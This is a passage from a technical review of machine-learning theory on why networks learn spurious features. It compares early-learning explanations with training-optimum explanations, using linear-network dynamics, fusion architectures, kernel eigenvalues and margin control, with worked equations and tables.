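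Watanabe and colleagues have no general formula for the later phase, and they call the coupled equations analytically intractable. They give an upper limit on the phase's duration, proportional to 1/q, which holds if w₁ stays at or above its final value.

Their two equations apply to the running example because, with two inputs, any covariance matrix with unequal principal variances has a single spike. In the noisy-core case, the early phase brings the coefficients to roughly 0.44 on the core input and 0.61 on the spurious one. The later phase moves them towards 0.2 and 0.8. This phase is slow because q is only about a tenth of p.

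*Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) still assumes whitened inputs in the linear case that it solves exactly. A bias, which is a constant that a layer adds to its output, can break this assumption because it acts like an extra input fixed at 1, and its average product with any input of non-zero mean is not zero. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives the condition under which a network with a bias in its input layer still has a closed-form solution, and notes that in general none exists. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies correlated inputs in networks that process sequences, a question that related work had left open.

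### Why whitening the data does not solve the problem

In the usual examples, the core and spurious features are strongly correlated because both are tied to the same label. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82, in both the noisy-core and the clean-core case. In Waterbirds, the percentages imply a correlation of about 0.87 between the kind of bird and background. A spurious feature could be uncorrelated with the core feature if each predicted a different part of the label.

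An engineer could whiten the data before training. *From Lazy to Rich* points to a technique that whitens inputs during training and can make it more efficient. For the running example, the whitening that changes the inputs least gives the new coordinates

z₁ = 1.58x₁ − 0.71x₂

z₂ = −0.71x₁ + 1.22x₂

Both z₁ and z₂ mix the core feature with the spurious one, so neither one's learning curve tracks a single feature.

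Another way to whiten the inputs is to keep x₁ and replace x₂ with (x₂ − x₁)/0.71. In training, the new coordinate contains only the two noise terms. At test, x₂ no longer contains x₁, so the new coordinate is the spurious noise minus x₁, divided by 0.71. It now contains the core feature with its sign reversed, so the two coordinates are correlated again. Whitening the training data does not whiten the test data, because the shift changes the input covariance.

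Whitening also changes the course of training. With whitened inputs and a single output, a network with small starting weights grows along one fixed direction, that of the training optimum. In the noisy-core case, its coefficients on the original x₁ and x₂ stay in the ratio 1 to 4 once the weights have aligned early in training, whichever whitening is used. Both coefficients therefore reach half their final values at the same moment. Because whitening removes any difference in timing, an exact solution for whitened inputs cannot show whether the network learns the spurious feature first.

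### Four meanings of "exact"

Papers in this field use the word "exact" for four kinds of result:

- A closed-form trajectory gives the network at any time by direct calculation, as in the solutions for aligned, balanced and λ-balanced weights.
- A reduction replaces the full set of weights with a few equations, which may still need numerical solution. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exact and Rich Feature Learning Dynamics of Two-Layer Linear Networks*, follow two quantities in this way. For correlated inputs, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* simplifies the equations of a deep linear network with small random starting weights.
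- An exact end point gives the final predictor without the path to it. For the running example this is the easiest result to obtain, since the training optimum is CΣ⁻¹ even for correlated inputs.
- A high-dimensional formula becomes exact only as the numbers of examples and inputs go to infinity together. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) derives one for the loss of linear regression during training.

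In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington derived a formula for test error under covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Their model is random-feature regression, in which a nonlinear hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer is fitted. They let the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow in fixed proportions, so the formula is not exact for any finite network, but it agreed well with simulations that had 512 inputs.

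In this model, a shift is hard if it moves variance from directions that varied a lot in training to directions that varied little. Suppose the network has more hidden units than training examples and no penalty on its weights. Then, as hidden units are added, the error after the shift is a linear function of the error before it. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Adding hidden units lowers both errors and, for hard shifts, never widens the gap between them. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Across models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on a greyscale version rose by 1.37 points for each point gained on the original.

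These results do not carry over to spurious features, because a spurious feature changes the relation between input and label. In the noisy-core case, the best linear predictor is 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ in training and x₁ at test. A formula that Tripuraneni and colleagues give for ordinary linear regression shows what difference this makes. With m training examples, n Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ², the expected error from estimating the coefficients is

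σ² × trace(Σ_test Σ⁻¹) / (m − n − 1)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the noisy-core case, the trace is 3.2, compared with 2 without a shift, so the change in the inputs alone would multiply this error by 1.6. More training data would shrink it towards zero. More training data does not remove the weight on x₂, which is part of the training optimum.

The table lists the main results by the assumption they relax.

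| Result | Assumption relaxed | Still required | Meaning of "exact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | None | Whitened inputs, aligned start, squared loss, gradient flow | Closed-form trajectory |
| Dominé and colleagues | Aligned start | Whitened inputs, balanced start | Closed-form trajectory |
| *From Lazy to Rich* | Equal scale of the layers | Whitened inputs, λ-balanced start | Closed-form trajectory |
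| *Diagonalizing the Softmax* | Squared loss | Hadamard start | Reduction |
| Corlouer and colleagues | Noise-free gradients | Whitened inputs, balance and alignment throughout | Reduction |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Whitened inputs | One spike, one output, small start | Reduction, with a small error |
| Baldi and Hornik | Any particular start | Squared loss | End point |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Same inputs in training and test | Fixed random features, unchanged label rule | High-dimensional formula |

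## First explanation: the feature more correlated with the label is learned first

According to the first explanation, gradient descent starts by learning the feature most correlated with the label, which in many datasets is the spurious one. Once the network uses that feature to fit most of the training data, little error remains for learning the core feature.

The idea predates Waterbirds. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class, yet a network trained by gradient descent doesn't confidently classify an example that contains only the rarer one. The paper named this effect gradient starvation. The network learns to classify the examples using the common feature, so their errors shrink and the rarer feature receives little gradient.

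*Gradient Starvation* (2020) makes the same argument about any feature that the network learns faster than others. Its simplest example is a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units that separates two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal axis alone could separate them, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, several forms of regularization, and Adam (a popular variant of gradient descent) did not change this.

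Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured the order of learning on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-50 and, every few epochs, recorded its average output for images of landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone, and the background alone. The output for the background converged much faster than the output for the bird.

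They also proved a theorem for lazy training. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and let α be the fraction of training images whose background matches the label. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the average product of background and label when both take the values 1 and −1. It is 0.9 for Waterbirds, so the background would only have to be about 11% stronger than the bird. If it is, then early in training the loss falls below log 2, the loss from giving both classes equal probability, on images with the usual background and rises above log 2 on images with the unusual background. The theorem takes the two strengths as given, so it doesn't establish that backgrounds are stronger than birds.

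Some remedies depend on this order. Just Train Twice, for example, uses an early stage of training to find the examples that contradict the spurious feature, then gives them more weight. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that the method assumes that spurious features are learned faster, and that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification.

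### One label gives one mode

The 1/s law would provide that justification if the core and spurious features each had a mode, because the network would then learn the feature with the stronger mode first. But a single label gives C only one mode, so a fully connected linear network learns both features in the same transition, however much their correlations with the label differ.

A network with one hidden unit shows why. It computes b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), so the coefficients on the core and spurious inputs are v₁ = ba₁ and v₂ = ba₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be the average products of each input with the remaining error. Gradient flow gives

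τ da₁/dt = be₁

τ da₂/dt = be₂

Both inputs pass through the same weight b. As b grows, the network learns both faster, so it cannot finish learning one input while the other's weight stays near zero.

In the clean-core case, with small starting weights, the core and spurious coefficients rise together in the ratio 1 to 1.1, reaching about 0.44 and 0.49. They then move more slowly to the training optimum of 0.8 and 0.2. The network relies too heavily on the spurious input for a while, but it uses the core input throughout. The difference in correlation affects the ratio in which the coefficients first grow, but it doesn't make the network learn the two features at separate times.

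Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, list linear networks with a single output as an exception to learning in stages. A single hidden unit can represent every function such a network can compute, so there is no simpler intermediate solution at which training could pause. Giving a two-class network one output per class doesn't create stages, because once the labels have mean zero, each output is the negative of the other and C still has one mode.

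With more than two classes, C can have several modes of different strengths, and the network can learn them at different times. But a mode need not correspond to a single feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a bright pixel to each MNIST image at a position that depended on the digit. The pixel and the handwritten shape predict the same ten labels, so each mode of these data links a group of labels to both shapes and pixels. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore use the growth of modes as a mental model for the growth of the two features, which they measured in a nonlinear convolutional network.

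Dragutinović and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that aims to make all the nonzero singular values of each weight update equal. In linear networks, a simplified version of Muon grows all modes at the same speed. In the experiment, gradient descent relied on the digit alone for longer than Muon did before starting to use the pixel. At its best point in training, gradient descent classified digits without the pixel more accurately than Muon did. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, this advantage shrank and then reversed. The result supports the claim that gradient descent learns stronger features first, which favors a spurious feature only when it is the stronger one.

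### Separate pathways

Two features that predict a single label can be learned at different times if they reach the output through separate weights. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) studied this in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, using networks that combine two kinds of input, called modalities. Practitioners had found that such networks often neglect one modality. For instance, models that answer questions about pictures tend to rely on the wording of the question and ignore the picture.

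A network can combine the two modalities at different depths. In early fusion, the first layer receives both, as in a fully connected network. In late fusion, each modality has its own stack of layers, and the network adds the results at the output. In intermediate fusion, each modality first passes through some layers of its own, and then both pass through shared layers. Zhang, Latham and Saxe analysed all three with a single label, squared loss and small random starting weights, without assuming whitened inputs.

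For the running example, the smallest late-fusion network computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, so its coefficients are v₁ = a₁b₁ and v₂ = a₂b₂. Suppose a₁ and b₁ are zero but the spurious pathway already fits the label as well as it can. The gradient of a₁ contains the factor b₁, and the gradient of b₁ contains the factor a₁, so neither weight changes and the network is at a saddle. In early fusion, the shared weight b is nonzero at that point, so the core coefficient starts to grow immediately.

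The gradient is zero at four kinds of points in a late-fusion network:

- both coefficients are zero;
- only the core input has a coefficient, which is its best value when used alone;
- only the spurious input has a coefficient, again its best value when used alone;
- both coefficients are at the training optimum.

An early-fusion network has fixed points only at zero and at the optimum. A late-fusion network also has saddles that use a single input. It starts near zero, pauses near one of these saddles, and then moves to the optimum. During the pause, the loss plateaus and the network's output barely depends on the other input.

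### The two learning times

Call the input learned first A and the other B. For single inputs that correlate positively with the label, let c_A and c_B be their average products with it, σ_A² the variance of A, and σ_AB the covariance of A and B. The starting weights have size ε. Zhang, Latham and Saxe define a learning time as the time at which an input's coefficient reaches half of its plateau. Keeping only the leading term for small ε, they obtain

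t_A = (τ/c_A) ln(1/ε)

t_B = t_A + τ(1 − c_B/c_A) ln(1/ε) / |c_B − c_Aσ_AB/σ_A²|

For modalities with many coordinates, vectors and matrices replace these numbers, and the lengths of the vectors replace the absolute values.

The first formula is the 1/s law with c_A as the strength. The second follows from how the weights of B grow before and after t_A. They first grow exponentially at the rate c_B/τ, and by t_A they have covered only a fraction c_B/c_A of the distance from ε to 1 on a logarithmic scale. They cover the rest at a different rate, because A has reached the coefficient c_A/σ_A² and already explains the part of the label it shares with B. The average product of B with the remaining error is now c_B − c_Aσ_AB/σ_A².

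Dividing the two times removes ε and τ:

t_B/t_A = 1 + (c_A − c_B) / |c_B − c_Aσ_AB/σ_A²|

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the ratio is c_A/c_B. Correlation can make the ratio much larger, because learning A then removes most of the error that the network would have used to learn B. This resembles gradient starvation, although under squared loss the effect occurs only when the inputs are correlated. If A and B are perfectly correlated, the denominator is zero and the network never learns B. Simulations by Zhang, Latham and Saxe confirmed that stronger correlation between the inputs and a larger gap between c_A and c_B both lengthen the plateau.

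### The running example with separate pathways

In both cases of the running example, the spurious input has the larger average product with the label, so a late-fusion network learns it first and it takes the role of A. The table shows the results of the formulas for c_A = 1.4 or 1.1, c_B = 1, σ_A² = 1.5 and σ_AB = 1.

| | Noisy-core case | Clean-core case |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious coefficient on the plateau | 1.4/1.5 = 0.933 | 1.1/1.5 = 0.733 |
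| Average product of core input and remaining error | 1 − 0.933 = 0.067 | 1 − 0.733 = 0.267 |
| Core learning time divided by spurious learning time | 1 + 0.4/0.067 = 7 | 1 + 0.1/0.267 = 1.375 |
| Final coefficients, core and spurious | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Test error on the plateau | 1.49 | 1.32 |
| Test error at the end | 1.10 | 0.16 |

The network takes 7 times as long to learn the core input as the spurious one in the noisy-core case, and about 1.4 times as long in the clean-core case. The arithmetic simplifies to

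ratio = 1 + core noise variance × variance of x₂ / spurious noise variance

The ratio therefore grows without limit as the spurious noise shrinks. A spurious feature that reproduced the label perfectly would leave no error for the core feature to reduce. If the core feature had no noise, the ratio would be 1 and neither input would be learned faster at the start.

The spurious coefficient also rises above its final value in both cases. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this mis-attribution. Until the network learns B, its coefficient on A includes part of B's contribution to the label. This coefficient overshoots if the inputs are positively correlated and undershoots if they are negatively correlated, and it is corrected once the network learns B. In the noisy-core case, the overshoot is small, and the spurious coefficient falls from 0.93 to 0.8. In the clean-core case, it climbs towards 0.73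 and then falls to 0.2. A network stopped on that plateau would have a test error of 1.32, which is worse than the 1.1 from always predicting zero, but further training corrects most of this.

These numbers describe the limit of extremely small starting weights. The whole course of training follows from two equations if a and b start equal in each pathway:

τ dv₁/dt = 2v₁(1 − v₁ − v₂)

τ dv₂/dt = 2v₂(c₂ − v₁ − 1.5v₂)

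Here c₂ is 1.4 or 1.1. Ecologists use equations of this form for two species that compete for the same food. Solving them with starting weights of 0.001 gives a ratio between 4 and 5 in the noisy-core case. In the clean-core case, the spurious coefficient peaks at about 0.54 instead of 0.73, because the core coefficient grows almost as fast and is already competing with it. The starting weights would have to be around 10⁻¹¹ for the core coefficient to be as low as 0.01 when the spurious one rises. With ordinary starting weights, the clean-core case therefore has an overshoot but no real plateau.

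An ordinary image classifier passes the bird and the background through the same layers, so its architecture is closer to early fusion. The late-fusion formulas would describe it only if training produced largely separate hidden units for the two features, and linear theory cannot show whether that happens.

### Superficial modality preference

The order of learning depends on c_A and c_B, but these don't measure how useful an input is. If a network uses input A alone, the loss falls by ½c_A²/σ_A². Zhang, Latham and Saxe speak of superficial modality preference when a network first learns the input that lowers the loss less. For single inputs, this requires two inequalities:

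c_A > c_B

c_A²/σ_A² < c_B²/σ_B²

Suppose y = x_A + 3x_B, where x_A and x_B are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1. Their average products with the label are 4 and 3, so a late-fusion network learns x_A first. This happens because x_A varies more, even though it contributes only 4 to the variance of the label, compared with 9 for x_B.

The clean-core case meets both inequalities. The spurious input has a larger average product than the core input, 1.1 compared with 1, but 1.1²/1.5 is 0.81, which is less than the core input's 1. The noisy-core case meets only the first inequality, since 1.4²/1.5 is 1.31. In that case the spurious input is the better predictor of the training labels, so the network's preference for it is not superficial.

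The second inequality compares squared correlation coefficients, apart from a factor that both sides share, so "more correlated with the label" can have two meanings. In the clean-core case, the correlation coefficient with the label is 0.95 for the core input and 0.86 for the spurious input, but a late-fusion network learns the spurious input first because its scale is larger. Dividing each input by its standard deviation would reduce the spurious input's average product to 0.90, and the network would then learn the core input first. In the noisy-core case, the spurious input would still have the larger average product after the same rescaling, at 1.14. This rescaling isn't possible for photographs, because their core and spurious features are not separate coordinates.

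*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives an example of this preference in a toy task with two sensors. The network learned one sensor first, although learning the other reduced the loss more. The paper concludes that such models can overfit the sensor they learn faster and make poor use of the two together.

### Fusion depth and scarce data

Adding layers to a late-fusion network slows the learning of both modalities by the same factor, so the ratio of their learning times is the same as with two layers. In intermediate fusion, the ratio is smaller, and it shrinks further the earlier the network combines the modalities. By the time the network has learned modality A, the shared layers have grown away from zero. Only modality B's own layers still have to grow, and the larger shared weights speed up their growth. Zhang, Latham and Saxe found the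 same trend in simulations of deep linear networks.

With plentiful data, the plateau is temporary. A late-fusion network eventually reaches the same training optimum as an early-fusion one, and in simulations both ended with lower test error than a network that received only one modality. The test data came from the training distribution, so these results do not show how the networks perform under distribution shift.

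Scarce data can make the bias permanent. When a network has fewer training examples than input coordinates, it begins to fit noise in A during the plateau, so the test error rises while the training loss hardly changes. The test error is lowest just after the network has learned A, but if training stops there, the network has learned almost nothing about B. If training continues until the network has learned B, it has already overfitted A, and its test error can be higher than that of a network trained on one modality alone. An early-fusion network avoids this problem because it learns both modalities in one transition, and training can stop right afterwards.

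This is one way that learning the more correlated feature first can cause lasting harm, even though each saddle is temporary. It requires separate pathways, too little data and a stopping rule based on test error. It affects the features that the network neglects, whether or not the favoured feature is spurious. A later section covers other ways an early preference might last.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe also simulated ReLU networks. They report that their results extend to nonlinear networks "in certain settings", which is narrower than claiming that the formulas hold for multimodal networks in general.

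### A linear classifier whose preference changes during training

A model with only one layer can also learn some features later than others. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear classifier trained on two groups of examples. Each group's inputs form a Gaussian cloud, and the two clouds are centred at opposite points, so an example's position along the line between the centres indicates its group. Each group's labels come from its own linear teacher. The classifier sees each example once and takes a gradient step on the squared error.

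The error on each group can be computed from the classifier's overlap with the direction between the centres, its overlap with each teacher, and its squared length. As the number of inputs grows, these quantities stop fluctuating and follow differential equations with a closed-form solution. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed closely with this solution.

To study a spurious feature, Jain and colleagues gave both groups the same size, variance and teacher, but tilted the teacher slightly towards the direction between the centres. One group then has mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative ones. Group membership is the spurious feature and the teacher's rule is the core feature. The classifier learns them on the timescales

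spurious: 1/(η(g + δ))

core: 1/(ηδ)

where η sets the learning rate, g is the squared distance of each centre from the origin, and δ is the variance of each cloud in any direction. In their main example, g is 16, δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, so the timescales are about 0.12 and 20. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the direction between the centres, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly. More than a hundred times later, it turns away from that direction and aligns nearly perfectly with the teacher.

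In this example, the spurious direction has the larger average product with the label, as the first explanation requires, but the timescales depend only on g + δ and δ, the input variances along the two directions. In a one-layer model, the average product with the label determines which way the coefficients first move, and the input variance determines how soon they settle. Input variances are the simplest case of the kernel eigenvalues that set learning speeds in the second explanation.

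Jain and colleagues then removed the shift between the centres and gave the groups slightly different teachers. One classifier cannot fit both, so it has to favour one group. The group with the larger variance has the advantage at first: if the teachers nearly agree, the initial rates at which the two errors fall are in proportion to the groups' standard deviations. At the end of training with a small learning rate, the classifier favours the group for which

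share of the data × standard deviation

is larger. In one of their simulations, the majority group had 80% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the minority group had a variance of 1. The minority group's error initially fell about three times as fast. The final comparison is 0.25 for the majority against 0.20 for the minority, so the majority had the lower error in the end.

When the groups have different centres and different teachers, the classifier's preference can change twice. It first favours a large group with low variance and mostly uniform labels, because the group's position alone predicts most of its labels. It then favours the group with higher variance, and finally the group favoured by the rule for the end of training. Measuring only at the start and end would miss the middle phase.

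They tested these predictions on real images with nonlinear networks:

- On MNIST, a two-layer ReLU network had to detect whether a digit was rotated. Digits 0–4 formed one group and 5–9 the other, and multiplying a group's images by a constant changed its variance. A group with only 10% of the data but larger variance did better at first and worse later. Unequal rates of rotation in the two groups added the third phase.
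- On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, they divided eight classes into two groups, with brightness in the role of variance. The dimmer group needed more examples to reach the same final loss as the brighter one. Changing its share of the data had almost no effect until late in training, as predicted.
- On CelebA, they tried different pairs of attributes, with one as the label and the other defining the groups. Some pairs, including youth and blond hair, showed a change in preference. Several others did not.

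The CelebA network was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, and Jain and colleagues trained only a new final layer. They were therefore training a linear classifier on fixed features, which is close to the theory but provides little evidence about how a network learns features. All three tests measured which group had the lower error. This is indirect evidence about spurious features, because a group can lose its advantage without the network relying any less on a particular feature.

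On synthetic data, the double change of preference also appeared in ReLU networks with two to five layers and in networks trained with Adam. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed the final preference to the group with higher variance. Jain and colleagues warn that shifting preferences may interfere with remedies such as Just Train Twice, which treat early mistakes as a sign of bias. The examples a network gets wrong after a little training may belong to a different group from those it gets wrong somewhat later.

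## Second explanation: the spurious feature is part of the best fit to the training data

According to the second explanation, networks use spurious features because these features help to predict the training labels. Any method that minimised the training error perfectly would still put weight on them, so the order in which gradient descent learns the features matters only if training stops early. Arjovsky and colleagues take this view when they write that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations" in the data.

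### The training optimum of the running example

Let c be the variance of the core noise and s the variance of the spurious noise. At the training optimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with both inputs, since otherwise a small change in one coefficient would lower the loss. For x₁ and x₂ in turn, this means

1 − v₁ − v₂ = 0

1 + c − v₁ − (1 + c + s)v₂ = 0

The first equation makes the coefficients add up to 1. Subtracting it from the second leaves c = (c + s)v₂, so

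v₁ = s/(c + s)

v₂ = c/(c + s)

In training, x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the same label with independent errors. The best combination gives more weight to the more precise measurement. Ye and colleagues prove the same result for core and spurious features with many coordinates. If the noise is Gaussian, no nonlinear function of x₁ and x₂ predicts the label better than this combination, so a more flexible model would use x₂ just as much.

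The average squared error that remains in training is cs/(c + s). The test errors in the table follow from the formula given with the running example.

| | Noisy-core case | Clean-core case |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Spurious weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Training error | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Training error, core feature alone | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Test error | 1.104 | 0.156 |
| Test error, core feature alone | 0.4 | 0.1 |

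The training error is 0.08 in both cases because swapping c and s leaves cs/(c + s) unchanged. Fresh examples from the training distribution would give the same error, so ordinary validation data cannot distinguish the cases either, even though the test error is seven times as large in one as in the other. The cases do differ in how much using x₂ reduces the training error, which falls from 0.4 to 0.08 in the noisy-core case but only from 0.1 to 0.08 in the clean-core case.

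*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* splits the squared error after a shift into the error of the predictor with its output averaged over the spurious feature, and the variation that the spurious feature causes in the output. In the noisy-core case these are 1.04 and 0.064. Blanking out x₂ at test would lower the error only from 1.104 to 1.04, while also restoring the core weight to 1 would lower it to 0.4, so most of the damage comes from the core weight being too small.

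More varied training data may not help. In the original example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the spurious noise has variance 1 and the data come from two environments, with core noise of variance 10 and 20. The best spurious weight is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. If each environment supplies half the data, the best weight for the pooled data is 15/16. Regressing on the core feature alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Their method, Invariant Risk Minimization, searches for this stability. It needs data from several environments because data from only one can't show which weight will change.

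The same reasoning applies to classification. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) considers a core and a spurious feature that each equal a class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the two features always agree about the class in training, the best linear classifier weights them in proportion to their means. Suppose the core feature alone would classify 90% of training examples correctly and the spurious feature alone 85%. The best linear classifier, which uses both, classifies 95% correctly. But on examples where the spurious feature indicates the wrong class, this classifier is right only 63% of the time, while the core feature alone would still be right 90% of the time.

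### Learning speeds in clustered data

The running example has only one core and one spurious input. Lim and colleagues studied the training optimum for data that form clusters of very different sizes. In Waterbirds, for instance, waterbirds on water form a large cluster and waterbirds on land form a small one. They compare how fast a linear network learns a feature with how much that feature influences the final output.

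For the speed they used the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, this kernel is the dot product of two gradients: those of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a gradient step on the example x′ changes the output at x. In a very wide network with lazy training, the kernel stays constant, and the error splits into components that shrink independently. Each component belongs to an eigenfunction of the kernel, a function that the kernel only rescales when averaged over the data. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. Under squared loss, the error along an eigenfunction falls as

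e^(−η × eigenvalue × t)

so the network learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first. Lim and colleagues define a network's features as these eigenfunctions.

For a linear network the kernel is proportional to x·x′. Its eigenfunctions are dot products of the input with fixed, perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared value of that dot product over the data.

The training data come from a Gaussian mixture. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, spread evenly in all directions around a centre μ_k, and all its examples have the same label, 1 or −1. If the centres are perpendicular to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of μ_k is

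σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. Large clusters therefore have large eigenvalues. If most of the training data contain a shortcut, the network learns the directions of the shortcut clusters first.

Eigenvalues are also small for directions that separate neighbouring clusters. A landbird on water may resemble a waterbird on water more than a landbird on land. The centres of the two water-background clusters are then close together, and the network is slow to learn the difference between them.

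### Why the spread of the clusters matters

At the training optimum, the weight on the direction of μ_k is, apart from its sign,

w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

This formula doesn't assume lazy training, because it describes the best linear predictor and not the path to it.

Four clusters in a plane show how it works. Two have centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and together make up 95% of the data, and two have centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and make up the other 5%. The label is 1 for the centres with a positive coordinate and −1 for the others. The horizontal coordinate is the shortcut, which is absent from the rare clusters, and the vertical coordinate is the core feature. Opposite clusters lie along the same line, so the formula applies to each pair with its combined share. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two coordinates, the average squared error is

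0.95(1 − w₁)² + 0.05(1 − w₂)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

The first two terms measure how far the output at the centres is from the label. The last term is the noise that the spread of the inputs adds to the output through the weights. A large w₂ improves the fit for only 5% of the examples but adds noise to the output for all of them, so the optimal w₂ is small. If the inputs have no spread, the last term is zero and both weights equal 1, whatever the shares of the groups.

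| | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, common direction | 1.05 | 0.951 |
| Eigenvalue, rare direction | 0.15 | 0.051 |
| Final weight, common direction | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Final weight, rare direction | 0.33 | 0.98 |

With a variance of 0.1, the best linear predictor misclassifies about 14% of the examples in the rare clusters and 0.15% of those in the common ones. A predictor with equal weights would misclassify 1.3% of each.

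The table also shows that the first two explanations are distinct, because a network can learn the spurious feature far sooner than the core feature and still end up using both almost equally. As the clusters get tighter, the difference in learning speed grows from a factor of 7 to a factor of nearly 19, while the difference in final weights almost disappears.

Lim and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in a plane. Changing each cluster's share of the data tilted the boundary between the classes when the clusters had substantial variance, but when the variance was very small, the boundary depended only on the clusters' positions.

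Learning speed can also fail to match influence if the centres lie at different distances from the origin. Eigenvalues grow with the length of μ_k, but the final weight shrinks as that length grows once the cluster is large and far from the origin compared with its spread. Lim and colleagues restrict their conclusions to centres of comparable length and list this mismatch as a limitation of using eigenvalues to judge a trained network.

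Lim and colleagues differ from an earlier theory mainly in how they treat the spread. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, also used the neural tangent kernel but assumed that inputs vary very little within each class. Lim and colleagues call this assumption risky because real clusters are widely scattered. The assumption removes the effect of cluster size on the final weights.

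The two papers also measure different things. Some use of a shortcut can be statistically optimal, so Hermann and colleagues subtract the best possible classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the trained model's reliance and call the difference shortcut bias. Linear models had little shortcut bias, while networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units had more. These results agree with the second explanation for linear models, whose reliance was close to what the best fit requires, but the best fit cannot account for all of the reliance in nonlinear networks.

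### Controlling the margins

The margin of an example is the network's output multiplied by the true label, which is 1 or −1, so a large margin means a confident, correct answer. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute shortcut learning to the tendency of cross-entropy training to find solutions with a large minimum margin. They propose losses that push all margins towards the same value.

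Lim and colleagues tested whether controlling the margins is enough. They analysed a method called SD, which adds to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the output. Under squared loss, the penalty divides every weight by the same number, so the boundary between the classes doesn't move. In the four-cluster example, a penalty that halves the weights changes them from 0.90 and 0.33 to 0.45 and 0.17. Under cross-entropy, the ratio of the weights approaches the squared-loss ratio as the penalty grows, so strong margin control replaces one biased boundary with another. In their experiment with four clusters and a two-layer ReLU network, the stronger of the two penalties they tried moved the cross-entropy boundary to the squared-loss boundary.

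This result is compatible with that of Puli and colleagues, because the data differ. In their linear example, the core feature is a single input that exactly equals the label. They prove that, with more training examples than input dimensions, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must put its entire weight on that input. Minimising squared loss also pushes the margins towards equality, which is attainable in their example. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, the core feature varies within each class, so no linear predictor can give every example the same margin, and the best fit favours the larger clusters. Margin control should therefore work best where the core feature is nearly free of noise.

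### Tests on ReLU networks and ResNet-18

Lim and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks, using a quantity they call availability, which measures how closely a set of labels aligns with the eigenvectors of the network's kernel that have large eigenvalues. They compared the availability of the true labels with that of a "shortcut label". In two synthetic datasets, the shortcut label was the spurious feature, which was the digit's colour in a version of Colored-MNIST and a small patch in the corner of the image in Patched-MNIST. Both features agreed with the true label in 95% of training images.

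The table gives the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, averaged over five runs. The results for the synthetic datasets come from a two-layer ReLU network, and those for the other two datasets come from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Cross-entropy with SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.073 ± 0.022 |
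| Patched-MNIST | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.018 ± 0.006 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |

All the averages are positive, as the linear theory predicts, and margin control does not remove the difference. But most of the differences are small, and the one for Waterbirds under cross-entropy is well within its variation between runs. On Colored-MNIST, the networks reached about 92% test accuracy under every loss, compared with over 98% for the same digits without the colour.

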